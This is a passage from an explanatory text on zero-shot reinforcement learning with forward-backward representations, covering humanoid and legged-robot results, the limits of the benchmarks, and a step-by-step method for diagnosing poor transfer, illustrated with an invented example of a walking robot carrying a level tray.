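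3. In a new environment, an exploratory policy records a short trajectory, and the transformer computes h from it.

A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training task vectors from a cone around h. Environments with different dynamics then use different regions of the task space and interfere with each other less.

Bobrin and colleagues trained on 30 versions of a four-room grid and of a point-mass environment, and tested on 20 unseen versions of each. For an ant walking in wind, they trained on 16 wind conditions and tested on 4 unseen ones, which is a small sample. Over five seeds, their methods earned up to twice the return of the baselines.

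Their theory also assumes that the training data covers the states and actions of the new environment. The method can recognise a new combination of familiar conditions, but the theorem gives no assurance about a corridor that appears nowhere in the data. Identifying the dynamics requires no reward, but it does require a short period of acting in the new environment, and a report should count this period along with the labels.

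### Humanoid robots

A humanoid is a harder test because most of its possible movements end in a fall, and undirected exploration rarely finds movements that keep it upright. FB-CPR, which Tirinzoni and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by pulling the policies towards recordings of human movement, which need no reward labels. It trains FB while the agent acts in a simulator.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on FB-CPR to control a physical humanoid. After training in simulation, the same family of policies can follow a demonstrated movement or maximise a stated reward. Hu and colleagues describe it as an early effort to transfer such methods to a humanoid robot. Their own quadruped test showed that FB can also produce simpler behaviour on a physical robot without motion recordings.

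The humanoid results are less general than the phrase "any reward" suggests, because the policies learned to stay close to recordings of human movement. They should do well on tasks that people perform and badly on others, much as InterEvolve had most trouble with kicking a box. A stricter test would remove one kind of movement, such as crawling, from the recordings and then check whether the policies can produce it when given a reward for it.

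The selected policy can perform worse than the best one in a family of humanoid policies, as the gains from better task vectors showed. Asadulaev and colleagues also report gains over plain FB-CPR in following recorded movements.

A fair comparison on a physical robot also requires a policy trained in the same simulator for a single reward. If both policies perform poorly, the simulator is probably the cause, but if only the family's policy does, the problem lies in the family or the task vector.

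### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the evidence comes from ExORL's datasets and the simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped of the DeepMind Control Suite. Bendib and colleagues note that common test tasks are mostly gaits, jumps and flips. These tasks overlap. For example, the cheetah's walking reward rises with forward speed up to 2 metres per second and its running reward up to 10, so a policy that runs at full speed gets the maximum reward for both.

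The tasks also have short horizons. For the locomotion tasks, Touati and colleagues set γ to 0.98, as did Jeen, so the effective horizon is 50 steps. A reward 200 steps away keeps less than 2 per cent of its weight. A short horizon is fine for running, where the agent receives a reward at every step, but it makes for a poor test of fetching an object from another room.

Researchers have studied manipulation less, and the results are worse. In Jeen's experiments, FB trained on the full RND data scored between 23 and 60 out of 1,000 on the Jaco arm's four reaching tasks, which don't involve grasping. On OGBench, the best average success rates in the comparisons described earlier were below 50 per cent. These figures are the most relevant ones for tasks that resemble assembly more than running.

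The other large omission is randomness, since Touati and colleagues used only deterministic environments. A simple first test is to make a simulated robot's actions fail at random, say one time in ten, during both exploration and testing.

### Tracing a failed transfer

A policy may score badly because of the data, the offline learner, the features, the task vector or the tasks used in training. If the test environment differs from the one that produced the data, the cause may instead be the change in dynamics or sensors. Checking this first, by running the policy in the original environment, avoids repairing the wrong part. If the policy works there, the change caused the bad score.

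1. **Train offline on the true reward, with the same data.** If this fails too, suspect the data or the offline learner. Try a second learner before collecting more data.
2. **If that training succeeds, check how well the features fit the reward.** Use labelled states that played no part in the fit, and look separately at the states with high rewards. If the fit is bad, suspect the features.
3. **If the fit is good, suspect the task vector.** Run the policies for other vectors and score them with the true reward. If one does much better, the family contains a good policy and the method of choosing the vector missed it.
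4. **If no vector does better, suspect the training tasks.** Check how often training produced vectors close to the one for the wanted reward.

The second learner matters because the first can fail on data that is still useful. In one of Jeen's tests, with 100,000 transitions of random actions in the maze, TD3 scored 0 for reaching the top left goal and FB scored 18. A learner designed for reaching goals scored 925 with the same transitions. If the data is at fault, it is better to train a new family on better data than to continue training the old one. In Jeen's tests, families trained first on poor data and then on good data did no better than families trained only on good data.

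A bad fit is a reason for suspicion rather than proof, as goal 3 on the ring showed. The number of independent features is another clue. In the maze, Touati and colleagues found that all the feature dimensions really varied in the methods that worked, but only about a third or less did in the five methods that failed. On the quadruped, however, one method did very well with only 15 per cent of its dimensions varying. Plotting the features is even less reliable. An autoencoder's features formed a recognisable map of the maze, but its policies averaged 4 points with RND data, compared with 710 for FB.

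In an invented example, a team wants a simulated four-legged robot to walk while keeping a tray level. The maximum return is 1,000, and the policy from the team's FB family averages 210 over five seeds.

The team first trains TD3 on the same data with the true reward. TD3 scores 720, so the data and the learner are good enough. The team then finds that the fitted reward captures only 8 per cent of the variation in the true reward, with the largest errors when the tray tilts. When the team retrains the family with B receiving only the robot's speed and the tray's angle, the fit improves to 85 per cent and the return to 390.

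That is still far below 720, although the fit is now good. The team tries 200 task vectors near the fitted one. The best scores 450 in the search but only 400 when the team runs it again, because the highest of 200 noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. The task vector is therefore not the main problem, unless a much better one lies further away. The training tasks are a more likely cause, since fewer than one in a thousand rewarded both walking and a level tray. When the team retrains with a fifth of the training vectors drawn from near the wanted one, the return rises to 650, or 90 per cent of 720.

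This 90 per cent does not measure transfer, because the team has now designed the family around the reward. To measure transfer, the team picks a reward it has not yet used, one for walking sideways while keeping the tray level. The family scores 540 and a new TD3 policy scores 700, so the team should report 77 per cent, along with both scores.
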